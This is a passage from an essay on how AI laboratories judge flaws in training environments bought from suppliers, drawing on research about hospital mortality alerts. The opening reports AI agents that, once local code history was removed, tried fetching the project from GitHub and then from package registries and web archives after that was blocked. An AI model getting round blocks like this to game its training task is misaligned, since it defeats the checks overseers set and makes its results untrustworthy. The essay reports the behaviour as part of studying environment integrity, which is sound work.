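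They also kept reading samples after the repair, and found attempts they would have missed had they stopped at the first explanation. With the local history gone, agents tried to download the project from GitHub. When Poolside blocked that, the agents looked in package registries and web archives.

A supplier's explanation can likewise be true but incomplete. *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 mortality alerts that the English regulator had asked hospitals to investigate. Hospitals found care they could improve in 69% of cases and problems with their data coding in 50%. At least 19% of cases therefore involved both, so a coding error did not show that care was good. In 13%, the hospitals found nothing to improve or only an unusual mix of patients. These were the hospitals' own conclusions, and the true share of cases with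 poor care may have been higher.

### Treating suppliers as suspects

The best argument for suspicion is that a competent attacker would make a planted flaw look like an accident. If laboratories accept every plausible excuse, such an attacker risks little more than being asked to fix it. A supplier may also sell the same environment to several laboratories, so a slow investigation at one leaves the others exposed.

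But accusations based on weak evidence would usually be wrong. If one fault in 100 is deliberate and the evidence is ten times as likely when the fault is deliberate, about ten of every eleven accused suppliers are innocent. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* argues that penalties based on death rates are unjust and encourage hospitals to game the system, for instance by rating their patients as higher-risk. Suppliers under suspicion could similarly mislabel the difficulty of their tasks to look normal beside their peers. Worse, they might stop reporting their own bugs. They are often in the best position to find them, and Poolside got its quick fix because Scale AI cooperated.

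It seems better to apply the same technical checks to every supplier and to penalise suppliers for hiding flaws or failing to repair them, rather than for odd curves. The laboratory could then investigate intent only when carelessness does not easily explain the evidence. Contracts could require suppliers to include the full code history with each delivery and to report bugs promptly, which would give the laboratory much of that evidence without accusing anyone.
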